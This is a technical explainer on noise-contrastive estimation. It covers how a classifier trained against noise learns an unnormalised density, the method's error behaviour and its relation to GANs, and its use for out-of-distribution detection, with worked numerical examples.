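# Noise-contrastive estimation and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

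## Probability density, unnormalised models and unfamiliar inputs

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) is a statistical method for learning the probability distribution behind a set of data. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen of the University of Helsinki introduced it in 2010 in *Noise-contrastive estimation*. The method trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples, called noise. The classifier's output gives an estimate of how densely the real data lie around any given point.

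A learned density can be used to recognise inputs that differ from a system's training data. A neural network returns an answer for any input, even when the answer is meaningless. For example, an image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means catching such inputs beforehand so that a person or another system can deal with them. The learned density is a natural score for this because it is low where training data are sparse, so inputs with low density can be treated as suspect.

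Such a detector can fail because its density estimate is wrong, or because low density is a poor test of unfamiliarity even when the estimate is right.

### Densities and their constants

A probability density is a function that gives the relative probability of data near each point and that integrates to one over all points. The bell curve, or Gaussian, has in one dimension the density

p(x) = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)),

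where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a narrow interval around 0 receives about ninety times as many samples as an equally narrow one around 3. The value at a single point is not a probability. Shrink σ to 0.1 and the density at the centre rises to 3.99, which no probability can be. To get a probability one has to integrate the density over a region, a point that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, make before using densities to score images. Between −1 and 1, the Gaussian with σ = 1 holds 68% of its samples.

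The exponential in the formula sets the shape of the curve. The factor in front of it does not depend on x and only scales the curve so that the area beneath it is one. Without that factor, the formula is an unnormalised model, which is a non-negative function with the shape of a density whose integral is generally unknown. The integral is called the normalising constant, or partition function, Z, and dividing the model by Z gives a density. For exp(−θx²/2), where θ is the precision (one over the variance), Z can be calculated exactly as √(2π/θ), which is about 2.507 when θ = 1. Many papers call unnormalised models energy-based models. The energy is minus the logarithm of the function, here θx²/2, so low energy means high density.

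Unnormalised models are attractive because they are easy to write down. If f is any neural network that turns an image x into a single number, exp(f(x)) is an unnormalised model. However, no formula exists for its integral, Z. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, observe that numerical integration is very accurate in low dimensions but takes a great deal of computation in high ones. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only ten values for each number has 10³⁰⁷² points, and the network would have to run once at every point. Z also depends on the network's weights, so the whole calculation would have to start again after each training step.

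Some models are designed to avoid the integral. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predictions together. A flow-based model uses an invertible network to map images to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space. Both give exact densities but restrict the network's architecture.

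### Maximum likelihood and the free constant

The standard way to fit a density is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the sum of the log-densities at the observed data points as large as possible. This amounts to bringing the model close to the data distribution in a particular sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

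KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average, over samples from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p to q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with σ = 1 whose means are a distance d apart, it is d²/2, or half a nat at distance one and 50 nats at distance ten. The divergence depends on direction. From a Gaussian with σ = 1 to one with σ = 2 and the same mean it is 0.32 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.81 nats. If p is the data distribution and q the model, the divergence equals a fixed quantity minus the model's average log-likelihood, so raising the average log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount.

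All of this presupposes a model that integrates to one. Suppose that someone cannot compute Z and writes instead

ln p(x) = ln p⁰(x) + c,

where p⁰ is the unnormalised model, and lets the fitting procedure choose the log-constant c along with everything else. The right value of c is −ln Z. But adding 1 to c raises the log-likelihood of every data point by 1, adding 1,000 raises it by 1,000, and no term in the sum falls to compensate. The likelihood has no maximum.

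The shape of the curve is lost too. For example, if the data are −1, 0 and 1 and the model is exp(−θx²/2 + c), the total log-likelihood is 3c − θ. If c must make the area under the curve equal 1, then c = ½ ln(θ/2π), and raising the density in one place lowers it in another. The total then peaks at θ = 1.5, since a narrower curve would fit the point at 0 better but the outer two worse. If c is free, the total grows whenever c rises or θ falls, so the fit approaches a perfectly flat line of infinite height.

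Statisticians had developed several workarounds for this problem before 2010. One approximates Z by random sampling. Contrastive divergence approximates only the gradient of the log-likelihood, and score matching uses an objective that does not depend on Z. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead kept c as an ordinary parameter and replaced the likelihood with a classification objective that has a proper maximum.

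### What counts as unfamiliar

The builder of a detection system has examples from one distribution, the in-distribution data, and the system must flag inputs from any other. The builder usually has no examples of the inputs to flag. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few available seldom cover all the ways an input can be odd. For example, a factory that has photographed thousands of sound parts still cannot photograph every future defect. Builders therefore usually model the normal data alone and look for departures from the model. The detector assigns each input a number, the detection score, and flags the input as probably OOD if the score is below a threshold.

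*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three terms used for the task. Anomaly detection looks for any departure from a predefined normal state, such as a scratch on a machined part, and treats all normal data as one group. Novelty detection looks for members of new classes, often because they are worth learning from. OOD detection developed around classifiers, and aims to reject inputs that belong to none of the known classes while keeping the classifier accurate on the rest.

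Other authors draw these distinctions differently. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. That is true of density-based detectors, which need no class labels. Yang and colleagues distinguish a covariate shift, where the same kinds of object look different (a sketch of a dog instead of a photograph), from a semantic shift, where the kinds of object are new. This distinction matters for evaluation because a score that responds strongly to one shift may barely respond to the other. Most OOD benchmarks for classifiers test semantic shift.

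### Flagging low density

The classical way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to estimate the density of the training inputs and flag any new input whose density falls below a threshold. It goes back to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which identified novel inputs as an important source of error in networks in routine industrial use and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko's *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* modelled normal states as a growing mixture of Gaussians and applied a novelty threshold to it to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

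A classifier's confidence is no substitute for a density estimate, because low confidence marks the overlap between known classes rather than the absence of data. Some classifiers have a reject option, which withholds an answer when the highest class probability is low. An example that Bishop (1995) uses for another purpose in *Neural Networks* shows why this is not enough. Two classes follow Gaussians with the same variance, so the probability of one class given x is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If the means are −1 and 1, σ = 1 and the classes are equally common, the class probability at x = 0 is 0.5 and the input is rejected, although inputs near 0 are ordinary (the density there is 0.24). At x = 10 the class probability is within about two parts in a billion of 1, so the input is accepted, but the density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ and no training set of realistic size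 would contain anything close.

A common way to set the threshold is to fix the share of in-distribution inputs that should pass. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) give 95% as an example in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 1, this puts the threshold at a density of 0.058, so the rule flags every x further than 1.96 from zero, including one in-distribution input in twenty.

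Le Lan and Dinh add that infinitely many other regions also contain 95% of the probability. One such region is all numbers except those within 0.063 of zero, and a detector built on it would flag the most typical inputs. The density threshold selects the smallest region that contains the required probability. This choice agrees with intuition for a bell curve but is open to dispute for images, mainly because Nalisnick and colleagues found deep models that give some OOD images a higher density than the models' own training data.

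### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that pass against the share of OOD inputs that pass at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs higher.

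Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and three OOD inputs score 2, 0 and −1. This gives twelve pairs of one in-distribution input and one OOD input. The in-distribution input scores higher in every pair except the one with scores 1 and 2, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.917. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it.

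A second measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), fixes the threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, where "positive" means accepted as in-distribution. With only four in-distribution inputs, at least 95% means all four, so the threshold can be no higher than 1. The OOD input with score 2 also passes, which makes the rate one in three.

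AUROC and FPR95 can give different impressions of the same detector. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for a standard baseline that scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability. When the baseline has to separate CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from similar OOD images, its AUROC of 0.880 seems respectable, but its FPR95 is 48%, so nearly half of the OOD images pass. RMDS, another method in the comparison, raises the AUROC only to 0.898 but lowers the FPR95 to 39%.

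Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, although their frequency matters a great deal in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, a detector that catches every OOD input still raises about fifty false alarms for every true one.

### The image datasets

Experiments usually take one public image dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD. The same few names recur throughout the literature.

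| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing in the same format as MNIST |
| KMNIST, NotMNIST, Omniglot | Japanese characters; letters in many typefaces; handwritten characters from many alphabets |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 pixels |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format, with a hundred classes of object, plant and animal |
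| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street, colour, 32 × 32 pixels |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities |
| LSUN | Indoor and outdoor scenes, such as bedrooms and churches |
| ImageNet | A large, varied collection of photographs, often in a version with a thousand classes |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | A vast set of small pictures from the web |

The last of these was long used as auxiliary training data to represent the unknown OOD inputs. Its owners have since withdrawn it, which makes some older results hard to repeat. *FlowCon* (2024) left one competing detector out of part of its comparison for this reason.

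The difficulty of an OOD test depends on which datasets are paired. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) calls a pair near OOD when the two distributions are meaningfully similar and far OOD when they are unrelated. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is far OOD because CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, while SVHN contains digits. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the usual near case, though the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 vary widely in how much they resemble those of CIFAR-10. Leopards look much like the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, but oranges and oak trees look like nothing in it, so *FlowCon* classifies the pair as a mixture of near and far. Winkens and colleagues consider near OOD more common in practice. For example, a medical system will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases, but only rarely a completely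 broken sensor.

Near-OOD tests are also easier to get wrong. If the OOD set contains objects from the in-distribution classes, a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) therefore uses NINCO, a newer near-OOD set for ImageNet that avoids this contamination, and follows the OpenOOD benchmark in removing images that overlap with the training classes.

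## How a classifier trained against noise learns a density

Noise-contrastive estimation estimates an unknown density by comparing it with a known one. Suppose a sample of real data has 400 points in a small interval, and an equally large sample of noise has 100 points there. The data density in that interval is then about four times the noise density. The user chose the noise distribution and so knows its density. If that density is 0.1 in the interval, the data density must be about 0.4. This calculation doesn't require integrating over the rest of the space.

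Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, express the idea as a sum of logarithms:

ln p_d(u) = ln p_n(u) + [ln p_d(u) − ln p_n(u)],

where p_d is the data density, p_n the noise density and u any point. The user knows ln p_n, so the only thing left to learn is the bracket, which is the logarithm of the density ratio.

Counting points works in one dimension but not for images, because a small region of a 3,072-dimensional space would almost never contain several points. A classifier can estimate the ratio of data density to noise density without counting, because the probability that a point is data rather than noise depends only on the ratio at that point and the sizes of the two samples.

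### From labels to a density ratio

Gutmann and Hyvärinen start with T_d data points and T_n = νT_d noise points, where ν is the noise ratio. They label the data 1 and the noise 0 and pool the two samples. A point picked at random from the pool is data with probability 1/(1 + ν) and noise with probability ν/(1 + ν). The density of the data is unknown, so a model p_m stands in for it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a point at u is data:

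h(u) = [p_m(u) · 1/(1 + ν)] / [p_m(u) · 1/(1 + ν) + p_n(u) · ν/(1 + ν)].

The factor 1/(1 + ν) cancels, which leaves

h(u) = p_m(u) / [p_m(u) + ν p_n(u)].

Now let G(u) = ln p_m(u) − ln p_n(u) be the model's estimate of the log-ratio. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_m(u) turns it into

h(u) = 1 / [1 + ν exp(−G(u))].

For ν = 1 this is the ordinary logistic function, and a larger ν only shifts the curve sideways by ln ν. The output is 0.5 where the two densities are equal if ν = 1, and where the model density is ten times the noise density if ν = 10.

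NCE sets G to the model's log-density minus the noise's log-density, rather than to a weighted sum of the inputs as in ordinary logistic regression. Because the noise density is fixed, any change that improves the classifier is a change to the density model.

The objective is the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels, divided by the number of data points:

J = (1/T_d) { Σ ln h(x_t) + Σ ln[1 − h(y_t)] },

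where the sum over x_t runs over the data and the sum over y_t over the noise. With its sign reversed, J is, up to a scaling factor, the cross-entropy loss that most neural classifiers minimise. J can never exceed zero, and it approaches zero only if h is close to 1 at every data point and close to 0 at every noise point. If the model equals the noise density and ν = 1, h is 0.5 everywhere and J is −2 ln 2, or about −1.386.

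### The algorithm

In the lecture slides *Noise-Contrastive Estimation and its Generalizations*, Gutmann (2016) divides the method into choosing the noise, sampling it and running a logistic regression. The steps are listed below, with the regression written out.

1. Choose a noise distribution that is easy to sample and whose log-density has a formula. According to *f-GAN* (2016), the typical choice is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data.
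2. Draw νT_d noise samples.
3. At every data point and noise point, compute the model's log-density, ln p_m(u) = ln p⁰(u) + c, and the noise log-density, ln p_n(u). As before, p⁰ is the unnormalised model and c the log-constant. The difference between the two log-densities gives h(u).
4. Change the parameters of p⁰ and the constant c by a small step in the direction that increases J.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until J stops rising. The density estimate is p⁰(u) exp(c).

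The direction in step 4 comes from the gradient. For any parameter θ it is

∂J/∂θ = (1/T_d) { Σ [1 − h(x_t)] ∂ln p_m(x_t)/∂θ − Σ h(y_t) ∂ln p_m(y_t)/∂θ }.

Each data point pushes the model's log-density up at its location with weight 1 − h, the probability that the classifier wrongly assigns to "noise". Each noise point pushes the log-density down at its location with weight h, so a noise point with h = 0.01 has almost no influence, while one with h = 0.9 has a lot.

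The formula contains neither Z nor its derivative. Each step requires computing p⁰ and its gradient at (1 + ν)T_d points, which takes a neural network one forward and one backward pass per point.

Large datasets often do not fit into memory at once. Gutmann and Hyvärinen tested ways to handle this on a 40-dimensional Gaussian with 821 unknown parameters, 50,000 data points and ν = 10, using only 25,000 data points at a time. Keeping the same 25,000 throughout gave clearly less precise estimates. Drawing a new random subset after every two updates improved precision but slowed convergence. Starting with a small ν and raising it in steps to 10 made training faster again without reducing precision, although using all the data at once remained more precise.

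### Why the log-constant can be learned

Maximum likelihood cannot fit c because raising c increases the log-likelihood without limit. In NCE, raising c increases h at every point in the pool. This helps at the data points, where h should be high, and hurts at the noise points, where it should be low. As c grows without limit, h approaches 1 everywhere and the noise part of J falls towards minus infinity. As c falls without limit, the data part of J falls towards minus infinity instead, so the best value of c is finite.

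To see the balance in a small example, let the data be uniform between 0 and 1, so their true density there is 1. Let the noise be uniform between 0 and 3, with density 1/3, and let ν = 1. The model has the right shape, constant between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, but its height, exp(c), is unknown. One third of the noise points fall between 0 and 1, where the classifier can confuse them with data. The table gives the values for very large samples.

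| Model height exp(c) | h between 0 and 1 | Data part of J | Noise part of J | J | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | −0.511 | −0.305 | −0.816 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.288 | −0.462 | −0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.857 | −0.154 | −0.649 | −0.803 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.923 | −0.080 | −0.855 | −0.935 | 1.386 |

The log-likelihood keeps rising with the height. J peaks at a height of 1, the only value at which the model integrates to one.

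The gradient explains where the peak lies. Since c is simply added to ln p_m, the derivative of ln p_m with respect to c is 1, and the gradient for c reduces to

∂J/∂c = (1/T_d) { Σ [1 − h(x_t)] − Σ h(y_t) }.

The derivative of J with respect to c is zero when the values of h over all points, data and noise together, add up to T_d, the number of data points. With 1,000 data points and 10,000 noise points, for instance, the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1,000. If they add up to more, c is too high. The second derivative is −(1/T_d) Σ h(1 − h), which is always negative, so for any given shape, J has at most one peak in c.

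The model need not integrate to one during training. Gutmann and Hyvärinen aim to normalise it only for the final estimate, not for every possible setting of its parameters. Gutmann illustrates this by plotting J against θ and c for the Gaussian model exp(−θx²/2 + c), with true precision θ = 1 and ν = 10. The normalised models lie on the curve c = ½ ln(θ/2π), which includes the correct solution, θ = 1 and c ≈ −0.919. The optimiser can start away from this curve and change θ and c in any direction.

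After fitting, users can check that the model integrates to 1 by averaging p_m/p_n over new noise samples. This average estimates the integral of p_m, because the samples are drawn from p_n, which cancels the p_n in the ratio. In the example above, a model of height 2 has a ratio of 6 at a third of the noise points and 0 at the others, so the average is 2 instead of 1.

### The ideal maximiser is the data density

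Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, for a data density of any shape, J reaches its maximum at p_m = p_d if the samples are unlimited and the model can take any value at any point. This is the only maximum if the noise density is nonzero wherever the data density is nonzero. The theorem does not require p_m to be constrained to integrate to one, but the maximiser still does because it is the data density.

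The reason becomes clear at a single point. With unlimited samples, J becomes an integral:

J = ∫ { p_d(u) ln h(u) + ν p_n(u) ln[1 − h(u)] } du.

No constraint links the value of p_m at one point to its value at another, so one can maximise the expression in braces separately at each u. Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives p_d/h = νp_n/(1 − h), and hence

h(u) = p_d(u) / [p_d(u) + ν p_n(u)].

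The classifier's output also equals p_m/(p_m + νp_n) by construction. The two fractions are equal only if p_m(u) = p_d(u). This point-by-point argument does not work for maximum likelihood, because its densities must integrate to one.

The noise sets the scale of the model density, so the model does not have to be constrained to integrate to one. The user knows both the noise density and ν, so the relative frequency of data and noise at a point fixes the absolute height of the data density there. In Gutmann's more general explanation, NCE minimises a Bregman divergence between the true ratio νp_n/p_d and the model's version of it, νp_n/p_m. A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch between two functions and is zero only when they are equal. It compares the functions value by value and does not require either of them to integrate to one. Other choices of divergence lead to other estimators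 for unnormalised models, including score matching.

The noise density must be nonzero wherever the data density is nonzero. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data that are all positive numbers and noise that is all negative. At any positive u the noise density is zero, so h(u) = p_m/(p_m + 0) = 1 for every positive value of p_m, and changing p_m from one positive value to another leaves J unchanged. The classifier separates the two samples perfectly but learns nothing about the shape of the data density. Gaussian noise meets the condition because its density is never zero. Uniform noise meets it if its range covers all the data.

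J is equally insensitive to the model in regions that contain neither data nor noise. This matters for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input may fall in such a region. Gaussian noise has nonzero density everywhere, but a finite sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty, and the score there depends on how the network extrapolates.

The theorem describes an ideal case. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so it may be unable to match the data density, and its objective may have several local maxima. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove separately that the estimate from a finite sample converges to the true parameters as the sample grows, if the model family contains the true density and some technical conditions hold.

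### A worked example

Let the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 1, and the noise a Gaussian with mean 0 and σ = 4. Solving the formula for h gives the density in terms of the classifier's output:

p_m(u) = ν · h(u)/[1 − h(u)] · p_n(u).

At x = 0 the data density is 0.399 and the noise density is 0.0997, so their ratio is 4. With ν = 1 the ideal classifier outputs 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 recovers the ratio of 4, and multiplying that by 0.0997 recovers the data density, 0.399.

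With ν = 10, the same location contains ten times as many noise points, so the ideal output drops to 4/(4 + 10) = 0.286. The odds are now 0.286/0.714 = 0.4. Multiplying them by ν gives 4 again, so the density is still 0.399. The same holds at other locations.

| x | Data density | Noise density | Ratio | Ideal h, ν = 1 | Ideal h, ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.0997 | 4.00 | 0.800 | 0.286 |
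| 1 | 0.242 | 0.0967 | 2.50 | 0.715 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.0880 | 0.613 | 0.380 | 0.0578 |
| 3 | 0.00443 | 0.0753 | 0.0589 | 0.0556 | 0.00585 |

In this case the log-ratio is ln 4 − 15x²/32, so a logistic regression with x² as its only input could learn it exactly.

The example also shows that classification accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the density. With ν = 1, the ideal classifier labels a point as data if it lies within 1.72 of zero, and it is right about 79% of the time. With ν = 10, h never rises above 0.286, so the classifier labels every point as noise and is right for ten points in eleven. The full density can still be recovered from its probabilities.

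The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate. If the correct output at some point is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.98, the odds fall from 99 to 49 and the estimated density roughly halves. Outputs this close to 0 or 1 are typical when data and noise hardly overlap, a problem known as the density chasm.

### The origin of the method

The link between classification and density estimation is older than NCE. Gutmann and Hyvärinen credit Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, who discussed how logistic regression can estimate a density in a 2009 edition of their statistics textbook. In that setting, the model inside the classifier would be a density that already integrates to one.

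In 2010 Gutmann and Hyvärinen dropped this requirement by putting the log-density of an unnormalised model into the classifier and estimating its normalising constant like any other parameter. They proved that the estimator converges to the true parameters. A preliminary version had appeared at a conference in 2009. Their 2012 paper extended the 2010 definition to allow more noise points than data points, which introduced ν into the formulas.

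They applied the method to images from the start. In the 2010 paper, they fitted a large two-layer model and a Markov random field, another kind of unnormalised model, to natural images. Gutmann reports that by 2013 they had used NCE to fit a three-layer model with more than 200,000 parameters to 70 million image samples of 1,024 numbers each. The trained model responded to curves, longer contours and textures.

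### How NCE differs from a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell real data from artificial samples. A second neural network, the generator, trains at the same time to produce artificial samples that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) pointed out that NCE and generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same function, which for ν = 1 is the large-sample version of J. In NCE the noise stays fixed, and training maximises the function over a density model inside the classifier. A GAN has no such density model. Its discriminator outputs a probability directly and is trained to increase the function, while its generator is trained to decrease it. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the goal of NCE is to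 learn a density within the discriminator, while the goal of a GAN is to learn a sampler, a network that produces new examples.

If a GAN trains perfectly, its generator reproduces the data distribution, and the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for common and rare inputs alike. Its output therefore cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. An NCE classifier would also output 0.5 everywhere if the noise happened to match the data exactly, but the user would still know the data density, because it would equal the noise density, which has a formula. GAN generators usually have no formula for the density of their samples.

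Goodfellow also examined a variant of NCE in which a copy of the current model replaces the noise after every training step. At that moment model and noise are equal, so h is 0.5 at every point, and with ν = 1 the gradient becomes

½ { average of ∂ln p_m/∂θ over the data − average of ∂ln p_m/∂θ over samples from the model }.

For a normalised model, the average over the model's own samples is zero because the total probability is 1 for every θ. The remaining term is half the gradient of the average log-likelihood, so on average this variant takes steps in the same direction as maximum likelihood, but half the size.

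For unnormalised models, the variant loses most of NCE's appeal because it needs new samples from the model at every step, whereas NCE with fixed noise needs none. Gutmann and colleagues note that sampling an energy-based model typically takes Markov chain methods, which are difficult to scale to text and images.

*f-GAN* treats NCE as a special case of a GAN in which the generator is fixed, but Goodfellow concluded that the two methods are less closely related than people had believed, because no choice of discriminator can make a GAN generator's expected gradient match that of maximum likelihood. NCE training maximizes a single objective that cannot exceed zero, so with a smooth model it should settle at a point where the gradient is zero, though this may be only a local maximum. GAN training alternates between two opposing updates, and the theory available in 2014 could not rule out that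 they would oscillate without settling.

### A current use: correcting vine copulas

Statisticians still use NCE for density estimation. Kraus, Huk and Czado (2026), in *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach*, use it to correct simplified vine copulas, which are convenient density models but sometimes wrong. A copula describes how variables depend on each other once each has been rescaled to a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A vine copula builds the joint density of these rescaled variables from two-variable pieces. To make fitting practical, most users make the simplifying assumption that the dependence between two variables, given some others, does not change with the values of those others.

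Kraus and colleagues fit such a simplified vine to the data and use it as the noise distribution. It suits this role because it is easy to sample, has a density formula and already resembles the data. A small neural network learns to separate real observations from simulated ones. They convert its output h into a correction factor for each observation, ν · h/(1 − h), and multiply the vine's density by that factor. This is the formula from the worked example, with the fitted vine in place of the wide Gaussian. If the vine is already right, every factor should be close to 1.

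They first tried the method on simulated five-dimensional data that violate the simplifying assumption, using 10,000 of these points and 10,000 drawn from the fitted vine. The network correctly classified 84.6% of the points held back from training; if the vine had fit perfectly, its accuracy would have been about 50%. Most of the correction was in the tails of the distribution. In a larger simulation study, which varied the strength and form of the dependence, the corrected density was consistently closer to the true density than the vine's was.

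The method made a large correction on one real dataset and almost none on the other. The first dataset contains seven measurements of each of 4,177 abalone. With ν = 5, the network classified 83.3% of the test points correctly, which is no better than labelling everything as noise. Most correction factors were close to 1, and the average log-likelihood rose only from 10.186 to 10.268 nats. The uncorrected vine scored better on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

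The other dataset has 19,020 records from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten features each. With ν = 2, the test accuracy was 69.1%, only slightly above the 66.7% from always answering "noise". The average log-likelihood nevertheless rose from 6.743 to 7.144 nats, and the corrected density did better on both criteria.

These comparisons assume that the corrected density integrates to one, which is only approximately true when the classifier is trained on finite data. An integral of 1.09 would account for the entire gain on the abalone data. The telescope result is less vulnerable to this error, because the integral would have to be about 1.5 to explain it.

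## How accurate the estimate is, and which noise serves it best

The maximum of J lies exactly at the data density when samples are unlimited. A finite sample introduces an error that depends on the number of data points, the noise ratio ν and the noise distribution.

### Consistency and the size of the error

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true parameter values as the sample grows. NCE is consistent, for the log-constant c as well as for the shape of the model, if the noise covers the data and the model family contains the data density. For images, the second condition is at best approximately true. Gutmann and Hyvärinen add two technical conditions, which have counterparts in maximum likelihood. The value of J computed from the sample must approach its large-sample value for all parameter settings at once. J must also peak sharply enough at the true parameters, which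 rules out models in which two parameters have the same effect on the density.

The same paper derives the distribution of the error in large samples. Let θ stand for all the parameters including c, θ* for their true values and θ̂ for the estimate. As the number of data points T_d grows and ν stays fixed, √T_d (θ̂ − θ*) approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix

V = I_ν⁻¹ − (1 + 1/ν) I_ν⁻¹ m mᵀ I_ν⁻¹,

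where

I_ν = ∫ P(u) g(u) g(u)ᵀ p_d(u) du and m = ∫ P(u) g(u) p_d(u) du.

The score g is the gradient of the model's log-density with respect to the parameters, taken at their true values. It is large where a small change in the parameters would change the density a lot. The ideal classifier gives a point at u the probability P(u) = νp_n(u)/[p_d(u) + νp_n(u)] of being noise. A data point that the classifier recognises with certainty has P = 0 and adds nothing to I_ν, so I_ν measures the information in the data points that the classifier could mistake for noise. The first term of V shrinks as this information grows. The second term reduces the covariance further because the user fixes the numbers of data and noise points instead of leaving them to chance.

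The mean squared error, summed over all parameters, is the sum of the diagonal entries of V divided by T_d. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the typical error.

The earlier example, with uniform data between 0 and 1 and uniform noise between 0 and 3, is a simple test of the formula. Only c is unknown, so g = 1, and with ν = 1 the classifier gives every data point a probability of 0.25 of being noise. Both I_ν and m are then 0.25, and V = 4 − 2 = 2. With 1,000 data points, the estimated c has a variance of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the estimated height of the density is typically off by 4 or 5%. In general V = 2/ν, so at ν = 10 the standard deviation drops to 0.014. All of the error comes from random variation in how many noise points fall between 0 and 1.

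### More noise brings the error down to that of maximum likelihood

As ν grows, P approaches 1 at every data point whatever the noise distribution, so the choice of noise matters less. For a model that integrates to one by construction, m then approaches zero and V approaches the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, I_F = ∫ g gᵀ p_d du. This inverse is the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest covariance an unbiased estimator can have in large samples, and maximum likelihood reaches it. With enough noise samples, NCE therefore fits a normalised model as accurately as maximum likelihood.

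If the noise has the same distribution as the data, P equals ν/(1 + ν) everywhere. For a normalised model, the error is then (1 + 1/ν) times that of maximum likelihood, so it is twice as large at ν = 1 and 1.1 times as large at ν = 10.

A detector needs an accurate density rather than accurate parameters. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, convert parameter error into density error with a standard formula, in which the expected KL divergence from the data density to the fitted one is the trace of V·I_F divided by 2T_d. Under maximum likelihood this is the number of parameters divided by twice the number of data points. A zero-mean Gaussian in 40 dimensions has 820 parameters, so with 50,000 data points the expected divergence is 0.0082 nats. NCE with ν = 10 and noise equal to the data would raise it to 0.0090.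 However, the KL divergence is an average over the data distribution and gives little weight to regions where data are rare, so a small divergence does not guarantee an accurate density in those regions, where a detector relies on it.

### The 2012 simulations

Gutmann and Hyvärinen tested the theory on artificial data with known parameters. They began with a five-dimensional Gaussian, treating its normalising constant as unknown, and averaged the error over 500 random precision matrices. The error fell steadily as the sample grew. At ν = 1 it was clearly larger than with maximum likelihood, but at ν = 5 or 10 the two were close.

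The KL divergence between the true and fitted densities, computed with the estimated c, was sometimes negative, which is impossible if both densities integrate to one. In those cases the estimate of c was too high, so the fitted density integrated to more than one.

The next test used independent component analysis (ICA), a model in which each observation is a linear mixture of independent hidden sources. The four sources followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The unknowns were c and the 16 entries of the matrix that separates the sources. The noise was Gaussian with the same covariance as the data, and the results are again averages over 500 random problems. Going from ν = 1 to ν = 10 cut the mean squared error of the matrix by 53%, and going on to ν = 100 cut the remaining error by 18%. For c, the reductions were 60% and 17%. The step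 from 10 to 100 also makes each pass over the data take about nine times as long.

The large-sample variance of the matrix entries was nearly the same whether c was known or had to be estimated, at every noise ratio ν tested. Noise with the same distribution as the data gave a smaller variance than Gaussian noise at a given ν, but the difference vanished as ν grew.

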